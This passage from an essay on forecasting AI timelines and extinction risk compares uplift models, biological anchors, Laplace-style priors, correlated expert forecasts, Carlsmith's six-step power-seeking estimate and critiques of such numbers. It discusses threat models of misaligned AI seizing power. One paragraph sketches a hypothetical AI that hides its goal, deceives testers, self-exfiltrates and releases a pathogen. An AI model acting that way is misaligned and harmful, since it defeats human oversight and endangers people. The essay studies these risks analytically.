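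By August the AI Futures Project gave most weight to a different measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. The simplest version of this forecast assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 at the time of the forecast, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

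Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 adds only four months. Today's uplift matters more, and nobody has measured it well. Anthropic's staff estimated an average speed-up of fourfold, which would cut the wait to 13 months. A METR study found a speed-up as low as 1.04-fold, which would lengthen the wait to almost four years, though METR thinks that figure is too low. Better measurements inside AI companies could narrow this range, so technical knowledge and access should help with this question.

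The team also made forecasts from time horizons and from company revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this agreement encouraging. I give it less weight because the same few people chose the settings for all three. They admit that they may have unconsciously favoured settings that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his settings.

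### Biological anchors

Before these models, the best-known attempt to calculate a date was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report. Cotra, who had a degree in computer science, wrote it for Open Philanthropy. She used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system. Her lowest estimate was based on the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood, and her highest on the computation performed by all nervous systems over the course of evolution. She then estimated when someone could afford that much, given trends in spending, computing prices and algorithmic efficiency.

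Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. Her method did not have the flaw that titotal found in *AI 2027*, but the dates it produces depend heavily on its input trends.

Over five years, algorithms that improve by 30% a year become about four times as efficient, while those that improve by 60% a year become about ten times as efficient. At the faster rate, developers could afford transformative AI sooner. Cotra published each of her assumptions separately, so readers can replace one they think is wrong and see how the forecast date changes.

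## Choosing a prior and updating on evidence

Cotra's model needs estimates of how much computation a brain performs and how fast algorithms improve. A forecaster can also start by estimating the probability of human-level AI from only how long people have been trying to build it without success. That estimate can serve as a prior, which the forecaster then updates on more detailed evidence using Bayes' rule. People usually get a prior by counting past cases, but nobody has built human-level AI and humanity has never gone extinct.

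### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on each of the past n days. He assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible before any sunrises are observed. The probability of another sunrise is then (n + 1)/(n + 2).

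For AI, we can treat each year of research as an attempt that failed. After n failures, the chance of another next year is (n + 1)/(n + 2), then (n + 2)/(n + 3) the year after, and so on. When we multiply these fractions, almost everything cancels, and the chance of success within the next m years is

m / (n + m + 1)

Historians usually date the field of AI to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. That gives 70 years of failure by 2026, and a 26% chance (25/96) of success in the next 25 years. But today's systems rely on deep learning, which took off in 2012. Counting from then gives 14 years of failure and a 62.5% chance (25/40). The two calculations differ only in the starting year.

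A more serious fault is that the rule, applied in 1956, would have given researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, objects that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The ten-year figure also depends on the arbitrary choice to count each year as one attempt. It falls to 83% if each attempt lasts two years and rises to 99% if each lasts a month.

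### A more careful version

Davidson wanted a prior for AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He kept Laplace's approach but let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year. If that chance is 1/N, and failures lower it at the rate Davidson prefers, the chance of success within m years after n failures is

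m / (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the special case where N is 2. The table applies the formula to the 25 years after 2026.

| Chance of success in the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 26% | 62.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 13% | 18% |
| 1 in 300 | 6.3% | 7.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.3% | 2.4% |

The starting year hardly matters if the first-year chance of AGI is low. Someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from 14 years of failure and not much more from 70. The result then depends mainly on N, which Davidson tried to estimate from four reference classes.

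| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests | Davidson's view of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1 in 300, or 1 in 50 if optimistic | Most informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 | Weakly informative |
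| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least informative |

The data on conjectures were the best, but Davidson doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He had a list of 11 successful projects in the class he thought most relevant. They took a median of 75 years, and he had to guess how many failures the list left out. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a best estimate of 1 in 300.

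Counting calendar years also leaves out how much faster the field is now growing. If an attempt is instead defined as a fixed percentage increase in the total work by AI researchers, or in the computation used to train the largest systems, the next decade contains many more attempts. Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted researchers' work and 15% when he counted computation. He then combined the three, with a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and got 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1–18% by 2036 and 5–35% by 2100. He chose the weights by intuition and encouraged readers to try their own.

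A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Epoch AI's illustrated guide to Davidson's report, called the method "useless" because a "first trial" for AGI has no clear meaning. Davidson had anticipated a similar complaint, arguing that the trials are only a convenient way to spread probability over many possible amounts of effort, and that his inputs matter more than the exact shape of the distribution. He also tried a model in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. After a few decades, its yearly probabilities of AGI were within a factor of two of those from his original model.

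I find this a reasonable defence of the method as a starting point, but Davidson deliberately left out any evidence about how close AI is to AGI. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were still far from AGI. A reader in 2026 has five more years of evidence to add. To reach a 50% chance by 2036, someone who starts at Davidson's 8% needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 11.5. The required ratio is 4.6 for someone who starts at 18% and 99 for someone who starts at 1%.

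Technical knowledge should help more with judging that evidence than with choosing the prior, although an engineer may be better able to judge how relevant research before 2012 is to current methods. Davidson's work also weakens a popular argument for scepticism, that AGI must be far off because decades of research have failed to produce it. In his framework, a probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5% comes mainly from having expected, before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

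### Which past cases to count

Choosing a reference class is even harder for extinction. Modern humans have survived for about 300,000 years, so Laplace's rule gives them about a 1 in 4,000 chance of dying out by 2100. Counting only from 1945, when people first had nuclear weapons, raises the estimate to 47%. The record is also biased because people can examine it only if their species has survived, so they would find no human extinction in it even if the danger had been high.

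We could count new technologies instead. People have adopted thousands of them, often despite predictions of disaster, and none has caused human extinction. This suggests a very low prior for extinction from AI too, unless AI differs from earlier technologies in a way that matters.

Many people who worry about AI think a system that plans and acts for itself may be more like a competitor than a tool. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes superintelligent AI as "a second advanced species". Neanderthals, Denisovans and the small-bodied *Homo floresiensis* were all alive when modern humans began to spread around the world, and all three later disappeared. If we took these as three cases out of three, Laplace's rule would give the next such species an 80% chance of disappearing too.

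That figure deserves very little trust because it rests on only three cases, researchers still dispute how far modern humans were responsible, and none of those species designed its rival or could test it first. But the technology class also differs from AI in an important way, since a plough or a vaccine cannot make plans. The reference classes give priors from well under 1% to 80%, and the choice between them depends on what AI systems will be like.

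Technical knowledge can help with part of that choice. Researchers can study whether training produces systems with lasting goals, whether those systems behave differently when there are no signs that they are being monitored, and how easily people can correct or shut them down. The answers are evidence about whether "tool" or "competitor" is the better description, a question that also divided Field's respondents. But building AI gives someone no special knowledge of why species die out or which technologies people once feared, subjects that biologists and historians know more about.

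### The case for base rates and what "outside view" means

Despite these problems, there is a good case for starting with base rates where they exist. A detailed story about the future can seem likely just because it is vivid. Using a base rate makes people consider how often similar stories came true, and others can check the count. In both Tetlock's research and the XPT, forecasters found it hard to beat simple rules based on past frequencies or trends. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* adds that progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar power was remarkably regular over long periods, even though nobody could predict the individual breakthroughs.

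Forecasters often call this approach the "outside view". An outside view looks at how similar cases turned out, while an "inside view" works through the details of the case at hand. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, objects that people now use the term for many quite different methods:

- extending a trend
- deferring to a survey of experts
- averaging several models
- correcting for a suspected bias
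- dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction

He estimated that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class. The evidence for the outside view came from reference classes, but other methods benefit from its good reputation because they are called by the same name. Someone who says that AI extinction is unlikely "on the outside view" may have a dataset or may just find the idea weird.

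Calling a forecast an "outside view" can also hide how much judgment it contains. Kokotajlo found that people described Cotra's biological anchors model both as an outside view and as an inside view. He also quotes someone arguing that we have to rely on the outside view because nobody has ever seen AGI take off. He thinks this is backwards, since the outside view would work much better if we had seen it happen many times. When the cases are few and only loosely similar, he would call the method analogy. By that standard, the comparisons with Neanderthals and electricity are analogies.

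Kokotajlo recommended dropping both terms permanently. A critical reviewer of his post replied that people misuse plenty of useful words, and that asking speakers what they mean would be enough. Another reader still finds the distinction helpful, because some arguments rely on patterns while others describe mechanisms. I think the critics are right that people can keep using the words, but forecasters who do should say which cases they counted.

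### Other people's forecasts as evidence

Most readers can't evaluate the technical evidence themselves, so they rely on people who can. Suppose you think a new training method has a 20% chance of working, and an engineer who has tested it says it works. If she is three times as likely to say so when the method works as when it doesn't, your probability should rise to 43%.

If a second engineer, equally reliable, runs a separate test and agrees with her, you can multiply the odds by 3 again and reach 69%. If he agrees only because he read her report, he has told you nothing new, and your estimate stays at 43%. If he ran his own test on the same faulty data, your estimate should fall somewhere in between. In each case, you multiply the odds by how many times more likely he was to agree if the method works than if it doesn't, given what she had already said.

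The same problem limits what we can learn from a large survey, as the finance chiefs' shared mistakes showed. Suppose n experts are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Averaging their forecasts is then only as good as averaging this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the errors in experts' forecasts have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, 100 experts provide about as much information as 3.3 independent ones. Nobody knows the true correlation among AI researchers, but it is unlikely to be zero, because they read many of the same papers and try the same models, and some were drawn to the field by the same hopes for it.

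Agreement between methods can mislead in the same way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. It calls these methods independent and treats their agreement as a stronger signal, though it notes that they share important limitations. I would discount the agreement more heavily, because traders in prediction markets can read the surveys and the models, and an impressive chatbot release can affect all three.

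You can also count the same argument twice if you accept it and then update on the forecast of an expert who relies on it. If you expect AGI soon because METR's time horizons are growing quickly, and then learn that a researcher expects it soon for the same reason, her forecast shouldn't move you as much as it would have if you hadn't already accepted the argument. You still learn that someone who knows more about the measurements finds them convincing. Kokotajlo encourages people to report their "independent impression", meaning what they would believe if they deferred to nobody. Readers could then combine several people's impressions without counting one influential opinion repeatedly.

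### Counting one surprise four times

The XPT's AI questions show how large this error can be. As the section on tournaments described, domain experts gave a higher probability than superforecasters did to each of four results that AI systems later achieved. The likelihood ratio for each result is the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters' probability.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
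|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| All four multiplied | 0.20% | 0.0031% | 65 |

The four results were not independent, because they all depended on better language models. If they had been independent, they would have favoured the experts' picture of AI progress by about 65 to 1, and a reader who began undecided between the groups would have ended up 98% confident in the experts.

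At the other extreme, we can treat the four results as one surprise and use each group's average probability, 24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters. This gives a ratio of about 2.5 to 1, which moves the undecided reader to only 72%. The right ratio is probably closer to this than to 65 to 1, because the results had so much in common. The Forecasting Research Institute published the probabilities, but we calculated the ratios.

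Neither calculation uses a joint forecast. The institute's figures are each group's median answers to separate questions, and a different person may have given the median answer each time. The product of a group's medians is not its median probability that all four events will happen. A joint forecast consistent with these figures can't exceed the probability of the least likely event, which is 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters, a ratio of 3.7 to 1.

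Better questions would reduce the problem. Karger and colleagues wanted their early-warning questions to be closely related to the long-run outcome but not to each other. A fifth language test would add little to the XPT's four. Asking whether robots can do household chores, or whether hospitals rely on AI, would make it easier to judge whether the experts understood AI in general or just expected language models to improve.

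### When forecasters can expect to change their minds

A forecaster can reasonably think that next year's evidence will probably make her more worried. But her current probability must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold after seeing that evidence, weighted by how likely each one is.

Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election and is about to open a newspaper. There is a 99% chance that her confidence will rise to 100% and a 1% chance that it will fall to zero. Weighted by their probabilities, these outcomes average 99%, so she has no reason to change her forecast before reading it.

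In his AI example, you are 80% sure that GPT-6, then a distant future model, will be "scary smart". You would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Your probability today should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. If you say 10% today because the danger still feels abstract, you are ignoring a reaction you already expect to have.

The rule also limits the chance you can assign to becoming much more worried. Suppose you give catastrophe a 1% chance but think there is a 20% chance that you will one day raise that to 10%. Even if your forecast fell to zero in every other case, your average future forecast would be 2%, so 1% is too low today. In general, the chance that your probability will rise to x times its current value can't be more than 1 in x.

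This standard is demanding for people with extreme views. Carlsmith applies it to the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at one in five million. Someone with that estimate can give at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that it will ever rise to 0.2%. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe can give at most a 1% chance that their confidence will ever drop to 99%.

Some sceptics can still expect to become slightly more worried. In another of Carlsmith's examples, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will pass a sign saying so. You will probably see no sign, and your estimate will then rise to 10%. Likewise, someone who thinks that AGI is likely but probably safe should expect to worry a little more as it approaches, but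 they shouldn't expect their estimate to jump to 50% just because AGI arrived when they predicted.

Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake. In 2021 he gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then, which implies a risk of less than 8% if such systems exist. When he imagined facing machines that could outthink people at science and strategy, he realised he would be much more frightened than that figure warranted, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

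Expecting to be more afraid later isn't always a good reason to raise an estimate now, though. A person with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate today. Carlsmith also warns against using coherence to defend an old number. People rarely have a complete set of probabilities for everything they might later think, and if the old estimate was bad, they should say "oops" and change it.

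The better an engineer is at predicting what next year's models will do, the less she should change her estimate of extinction risk when they arrive. If she predicted the benchmark results correctly and still becomes much more worried, either she learned something else or her earlier estimate was too low.

### Do earlier and earlier dates prove a mistake?

In each of the three later rounds of the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave an earlier date for machines that can do every task, moving it from 2061 to 2042 overall. Critics could reasonably ask why the researchers didn't notice the pattern and choose an earlier date from the start.

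Three consecutive forecast changes in the same direction are weaker evidence of incoherence than they look. If a coherent forecaster were equally likely to move either way each time, she would move earlier three times in a row 12.5% of the time. But she might instead face, each time, an 80% chance that progress continues and she moves slightly earlier, balanced by a 20% chance that it stalls and she moves much later. She would then move earlier three times in a row 51% of the time.

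A forecaster who always reacts too slowly would produce the same run perhaps 90% of the time. The run favours the slow forecaster over the coherent one by about 7 to 1 if coherent changes are equally likely in either direction, but by less than 2 to 1 if they are lopsided.

Published timelines are also usually medians, and the rule about averages doesn't apply to medians. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 45% chance that AGI will arrive in 2035 and a 55% chance that it will arrive in 2075, so her median is 2075. She also thinks there is an 80% chance that next year's results will raise the first probability to 55%, and a 20% chance that they will cut it to 5%. The average is still 45%, so her beliefs are coherent, even though she thinks there is an 80% chance that her median will move 40 years earlier.

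The passage of time without success should push forecast dates later. Under Laplace's rule, the median wait after n years of failure is n + 1 more years, so each further year of failure moves the median date two years later. Between 2016 and 2024, someone who relied only on that rule would have moved their date 16 years later. The surveyed researchers moved theirs 19 years earlier, presumably because they saw progress they had not expected. The XPT's four AI results are direct evidence of such surprises.

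The survey can't show whether any individual was incoherent, because AI Impacts published group results and the respondents changed between rounds. A fairer test would follow the same people and record their probabilities for fixed events, such as AGI by 2040, every few months. If most of them kept raising their probabilities by more than their earlier forecasts allowed, across many events that didn't all depend on the same models, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation. The *AI 2027* team comes closer to providing such a record, although it published medians. Its dates have moved both earlier and later.

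## Multi-step risk estimates and the dispute over precise probabilities

The 5% estimate that Carlsmith later thought too low came from multiplying six probabilities. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) split one kind of catastrophe into steps so that readers could see which steps they disputed. The worry is that AI systems with the wrong goals would try to gain power over people, because power helps with almost any goal, and that humanity would permanently lose control.

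His argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from having power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
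| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
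| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Technical expertise seems most relevant to the first three steps, especially the third. Carlsmith expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in any situation. But he gave the third step a probability of only 40%, because a system has to behave well only in the situations it encounters and because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems. The fourth and fifth steps depend heavily on how companies and governments respond to early accidents, and the sixth is mostly a question of values.

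Carlsmith called his numbers unstable. Using low values for every step gave a result of about 1%, while using high values gave about 40%. His central estimate ranged from 1% to 10% depending on his mood, and by May 2022 it was above 10%.

### What superforecasters made of the six steps

Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, agreed to a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment for superforecasters to review his report and give their own probabilities. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). Good Judgment classed ten of the 21 superforecasters who reviewed the report as AI experts, which does not necessarily mean they had technical expertise. The reviewers first answered alone in September 2022. They then discussed the questions with other superforecasters on a shared platform and gave final answers in May 2023.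 The last three columns show medians.

| Step | Carlsmith | AI experts, 2022 | Non-experts, 2022 | Everyone, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible to build | 65% | 75% | 60% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 82% | 90% |
| 3. Hard to make safe | 40% | 65% | 40% | 58% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 40% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 14% | 10% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 20% | 95% | 40% |
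| All six | 5% | 0.15% | About 0.35% | 1% |

Compared with the other reviewers, those with AI expertise thought it more likely that safe systems would be much harder to build, but less likely that unsafe ones would do enormous damage. The two groups disagreed most about whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which knowing how AI works can't settle. The groups were tiny and their answers varied widely, so these differences may not be reliable. But the answers don't suggest that AI expertise made superforecasters more worried overall.

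By May 2023 the superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about each of the first three steps. The product of their medians for those steps is 42%, twice his 21%. For the last three steps, the product is 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%. They expected powerful AI that would be hard to make safe, but they also expected people to contain the problem.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little in response to the superforecasters. Their written arguments hadn't moved him much, and he was unsure how well their track record applied to questions about 2070. But he accepted that he had to lower it somewhat, because he would have become more confident if they had agreed with him. He suspected that good forecasters' main advantage might be how they weigh familiar considerations, which is hard to show in a written argument.

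The superforecasters' 1% is also higher than the product of their medians, 0.2%. As with the XPT's AI questions, the product of a group's medians needn't equal its median overall estimate. In September 2022 the product was higher, at 0.9%, than the median overall estimate, at 0.3%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks people shouldn't estimate probabilities by multiplying the probabilities of a list of stages at all. He argues that anyone can make almost anything look unlikely this way, including things that then happen. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, illustrates the argument with a forecast by Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2%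 overall.

By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%. As Arbital notes, 2% may have been a reasonable forecast at the start. The mistake was to assume that someone who had passed four stages would still have only an even chance at the fifth.

Suppose, for example, that a candidate must pass six stages in a race and is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong candidate passes each stage 80% of the time and a weak one 20% of the time, so before the race starts, the candidate has a 50% chance of passing any given stage. Multiplying six of these chances gives 1.6%. But a strong candidate passes all six stages 26% of the time and a weak one almost never does, so the true chance is about 13%, eight times as high. Multiplying gives too low a number because the stages are correlated, since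 passing one is evidence that the candidate is strong and will pass the next.

The correct formula uses conditional probabilities. For three steps it is

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

The multiplication formula is always true. Silver knew it, but applying it is difficult because people find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds after several surprises in a row.

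Correlation can also lower a later probability. A trillion-dollar AI disaster might frighten governments into acting, which would make complete disempowerment less likely. But Carlsmith expected smaller accidents first, so a disaster that large would also suggest that people had already ignored several warnings. A forecaster has to weigh both effects when estimating the probability of Carlsmith's fifth step.

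People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities. If each of six steps really has a 95% chance, all six will happen 74% of the time. Someone who cautiously says 80% for each will estimate 26% for all six, and every additional step makes the error worse. Arbital warns that people who have read about overconfidence may be especially prone to this error, and that motivated sceptics will be tempted to add more steps.

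Finally, some steps may not be necessary. Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates to avoid one. Carlsmith says his six steps give only a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because somebody might, for instance, build a dangerous system out of curiosity even without strong incentives. He thought such cases might add a percentage point or two.

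It is unclear how much the fallacy affects Carlsmith's estimate. He used conditional probabilities and checked his result with a three-step version, which also gave about 5% (65% × 35% × 20%). He admitted that this was a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in six steps.

Two reviewers gave overall estimates far above the product of their own answers. One superforecaster's six probabilities multiply to about 0.007%, but the same person put the overall risk at 5%. Another's multiply to 0.4%, compared with an overall estimate of 15%. These two may have answered the later questions without assuming that the earlier steps had happened, or had other routes to catastrophe in mind. Most of the other reviewers gave overall estimates close to the product of their own answers. They may have calculated those estimates by multiplying, in which case the estimates provide no independent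 check on the method.

### Counting the steps to safety

Choosing which outcome to divide into steps can also bias the result. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland objected that Carlsmith framed the problem as how the world could avoid a catastrophe, when the goal should be to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He thought this framing led Carlsmith and his readers to underestimate the risk. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, had made a similar objection, that it might be more natural to think of many possible routes to disaster than of one route with many steps.

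If lasting safety requires five things to go right, and you cautiously give each an 80% chance, safety has a 33% chance and catastrophe 67%. Reluctance to give high probabilities made catastrophe look unlikely in Carlsmith's version, but here it makes safety look unlikely.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes a similar way to exaggerate a risk, which is to slightly overestimate the chance of each of many routes to disaster. If someone lists ten independent routes and gives each a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 65%. If the true chance of each is 2%, the total is only 18%.

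Refusing to list any steps doesn't solve the problem. For example, a story might have a company train an AI system with a hidden goal. The system tricks its testers, copies itself to outside computers and earns money online. It then pays people to build a laboratory and releases a pathogen. The story contains six events, though it feels like one. Even if each event has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has about a 12% chance. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts.

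In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith defended his method by arguing that readers can't tell from a single number for the whole conclusion how many things have to go right or wrong to reach it. He also had a general doubt about his own argument, because it described "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such specific visions usually turn out wrong.

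One way to test whether a step is necessary is to remove it and ask whether the outcome could still happen. Without the pathogen, the system in the story might still take over by other means, so the 12% is the probability of that story rather than of takeover. The development of an AI system capable of overpowering people is a necessary step, because a takeover of this kind can't happen without it. Estimating the risk both ways, as a chain of steps to disaster and as a list of things needed for safety, would at least show how much the answer depends on the method.

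### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

Even a careful six-step estimate depends on judgments that nobody can test directly. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should ignore such estimates, though they don't object to researchers or companies making them. They worry that a government may restrict people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, because of a number it can't justify to those affected. They consider three ways to justify a probability and reject all three for AI extinction.

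An inductive estimate relies on past cases. Insurers, for example, can predict car accidents because they have records of millions of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no reference class is perfect, but they think AI extinction is much further from any past case than even the fall of the Soviet Union was. We can infer little from extinct animals or the industrial revolution about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. This objection is largely right, as the wide range of possible priors for extinction showed.

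Some of Carlsmith's steps have better evidence than others. We can study trends in AI progress and how companies behave under competition. But the overall estimate depends on every step. Changing only the fifth step from 40% to 5% cuts the estimate from 5.1% to 0.6%, however much evidence there is for the first two steps.

A deductive estimate relies on a trusted model. Narayanan and Kapoor give asteroid risk as a good example. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact must be to darken the skies and destroy agriculture. AI has no comparable theory. Carlsmith's multiplication is deductive, but its inputs are personal judgments, and multiplying them doesn't make them more reliable.

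A commenter on the essay added that the asteroid estimate leaves out what people would do if they saw one coming. If we expected to deflect every asteroid, the risk would be close to zero, but only because we planned to act, so the low risk would not be a good reason to cancel the plan. "Doing nothing" is much harder to define for AI, because companies already try to make their products controllable. A government therefore needs to estimate the risk both with and without a policy, since a single probability of doom doesn't show how much any policy would help.

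Without past cases or a good model, a forecaster can offer only a subjective estimate, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point out that the 75th-percentile expert estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI in the XPT was at least 100 times the 25th-percentile superforecaster estimate, and that the participants' written reasons contained no quantitative models of how it would happen. Scott Alexander, in *The Extinction Tournament*, noticed that the XPT's experts and superforecasters gave similar answers where there was plenty of past data, as with global warming, and disagreed about things that had never happened.

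### Whether a track record can help

We often trust people with good track records even when we don't understand their reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this doesn't work for forecasts of extinction, because someone who predicts elections well may not be good at predicting AI takeover, and because ordinary scoring methods barely penalize people who exaggerate tiny risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the scoring problem with two imaginary forecasters. Both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to show reliably that the forecaster without this floor is better, and about a hundred million with a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. They conclude that nobody could detect this kind of exaggeration.

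That conclusion is too strong. The calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so chance differences between the questions hide most of the difference between the forecasters. If both answered the same questions, roughly 80,000 would be enough to distinguish them by Brier score. If every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%, about 800 would be enough.

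A simpler test needs only one forecaster. If she is well calibrated and gives 300 unrelated events a 1% chance each, about three should happen, and there is only about a 5% chance that none will. Researchers could therefore find out whether someone overestimates the chances of rare events in general, although distinguishing a 1 in 10,000 chance from a 1 in a million chance would take far more questions. They still couldn't be sure that the result applied to forecasts of human extinction from AI.

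Narayanan and Kapoor are more positive about forecasts of AI progress, because the skill people show in predicting one milestone should help them predict the next. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman, who works for Metaculus, replied that probabilities make forecasters accountable, since others can track who is consistently accurate about AI progress. This is a good reason to publish near-term forecasts, but extinction forecasts still have no accuracy scores.

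### "We can't know" and "it's safe"

Alexander has defended giving probabilities to events that have never happened. Every election and war is unique in some way, but people can still give useful probabilities for them. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with him about the principle, but they object that AI extinction estimates in particular have too little evidence behind them.

Stating numerical estimates can also show where people disagree. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that people in congressional hearings and policy workshops often assume the risk is large enough to matter without saying how large they think it is. If they gave their estimates, others could at least say whether they were more or less worried. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this works in practice, because people interpret the same number so differently. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission,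 called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, which many people would find terrifying.

In 2023 Alexander also accused some sceptics of what he called the "safe uncertainty fallacy". They say that nobody can predict what AI will do, then assume that it will be fine. If we can't predict the outcome, we have no more reason to assume safety than disaster. A government that does nothing is also acting on a guess about how large the risk is.

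The charge only partly applies to Narayanan and Kapoor. They want governments to adopt policies that would help across a range of possible risks, even if the risk is negligible. But they also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. One reader asked how they could be confident of this if forecasts are unreliable, and whether their preferred policies would still be good enough if the risk were high. They argue that people who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof, which is a reasonable political principle but not evidence that the risk is low.

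Narayanan and Kapoor are right that governments shouldn't treat an extinction estimate as a measurement, and that forecasters should explain where their numbers come from. Alexander is right that weak evidence for a high probability doesn't show that the probability is low. A policymaker therefore can't settle the question by demanding better numbers from critics without stating her own assumptions.

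### The same people, 5% or 1 in 15 million

The way a question asks for a probability can affect the general public's answers more than their beliefs about AI do. In a study the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, members of the public estimated how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered with a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning. The first median is 750,000 times as high as the second.

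Asking for percentages probably pushes people towards high answers. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write 1% because it is the smallest whole number above zero. But the examples may push people too far down by suggesting that tiny probabilities are normal. Neither format necessarily reveals what people think, and many may have had no definite probability in mind before being asked.

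One of the institute's researchers later described this as a problem with measuring very small probabilities, rather than a sign that wording affects every survey question so strongly. That seems right, since a question format that turns a 5% estimate into a tiny probability may have little effect on a forecast of next year's benchmark score.

Experts may be less affected, since many of them work with small numbers. But the AI Impacts medians of 5% and 10% are also percentages, and some respondents might have given much lower answers in another format. Good Judgment's reviewers were experienced forecasters, but their overall estimates ranged from zero to 15%, with one at 0.000002%. The zero, the 15% and the 0.000002% all came from the AI experts.

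### Ranges and what they cost

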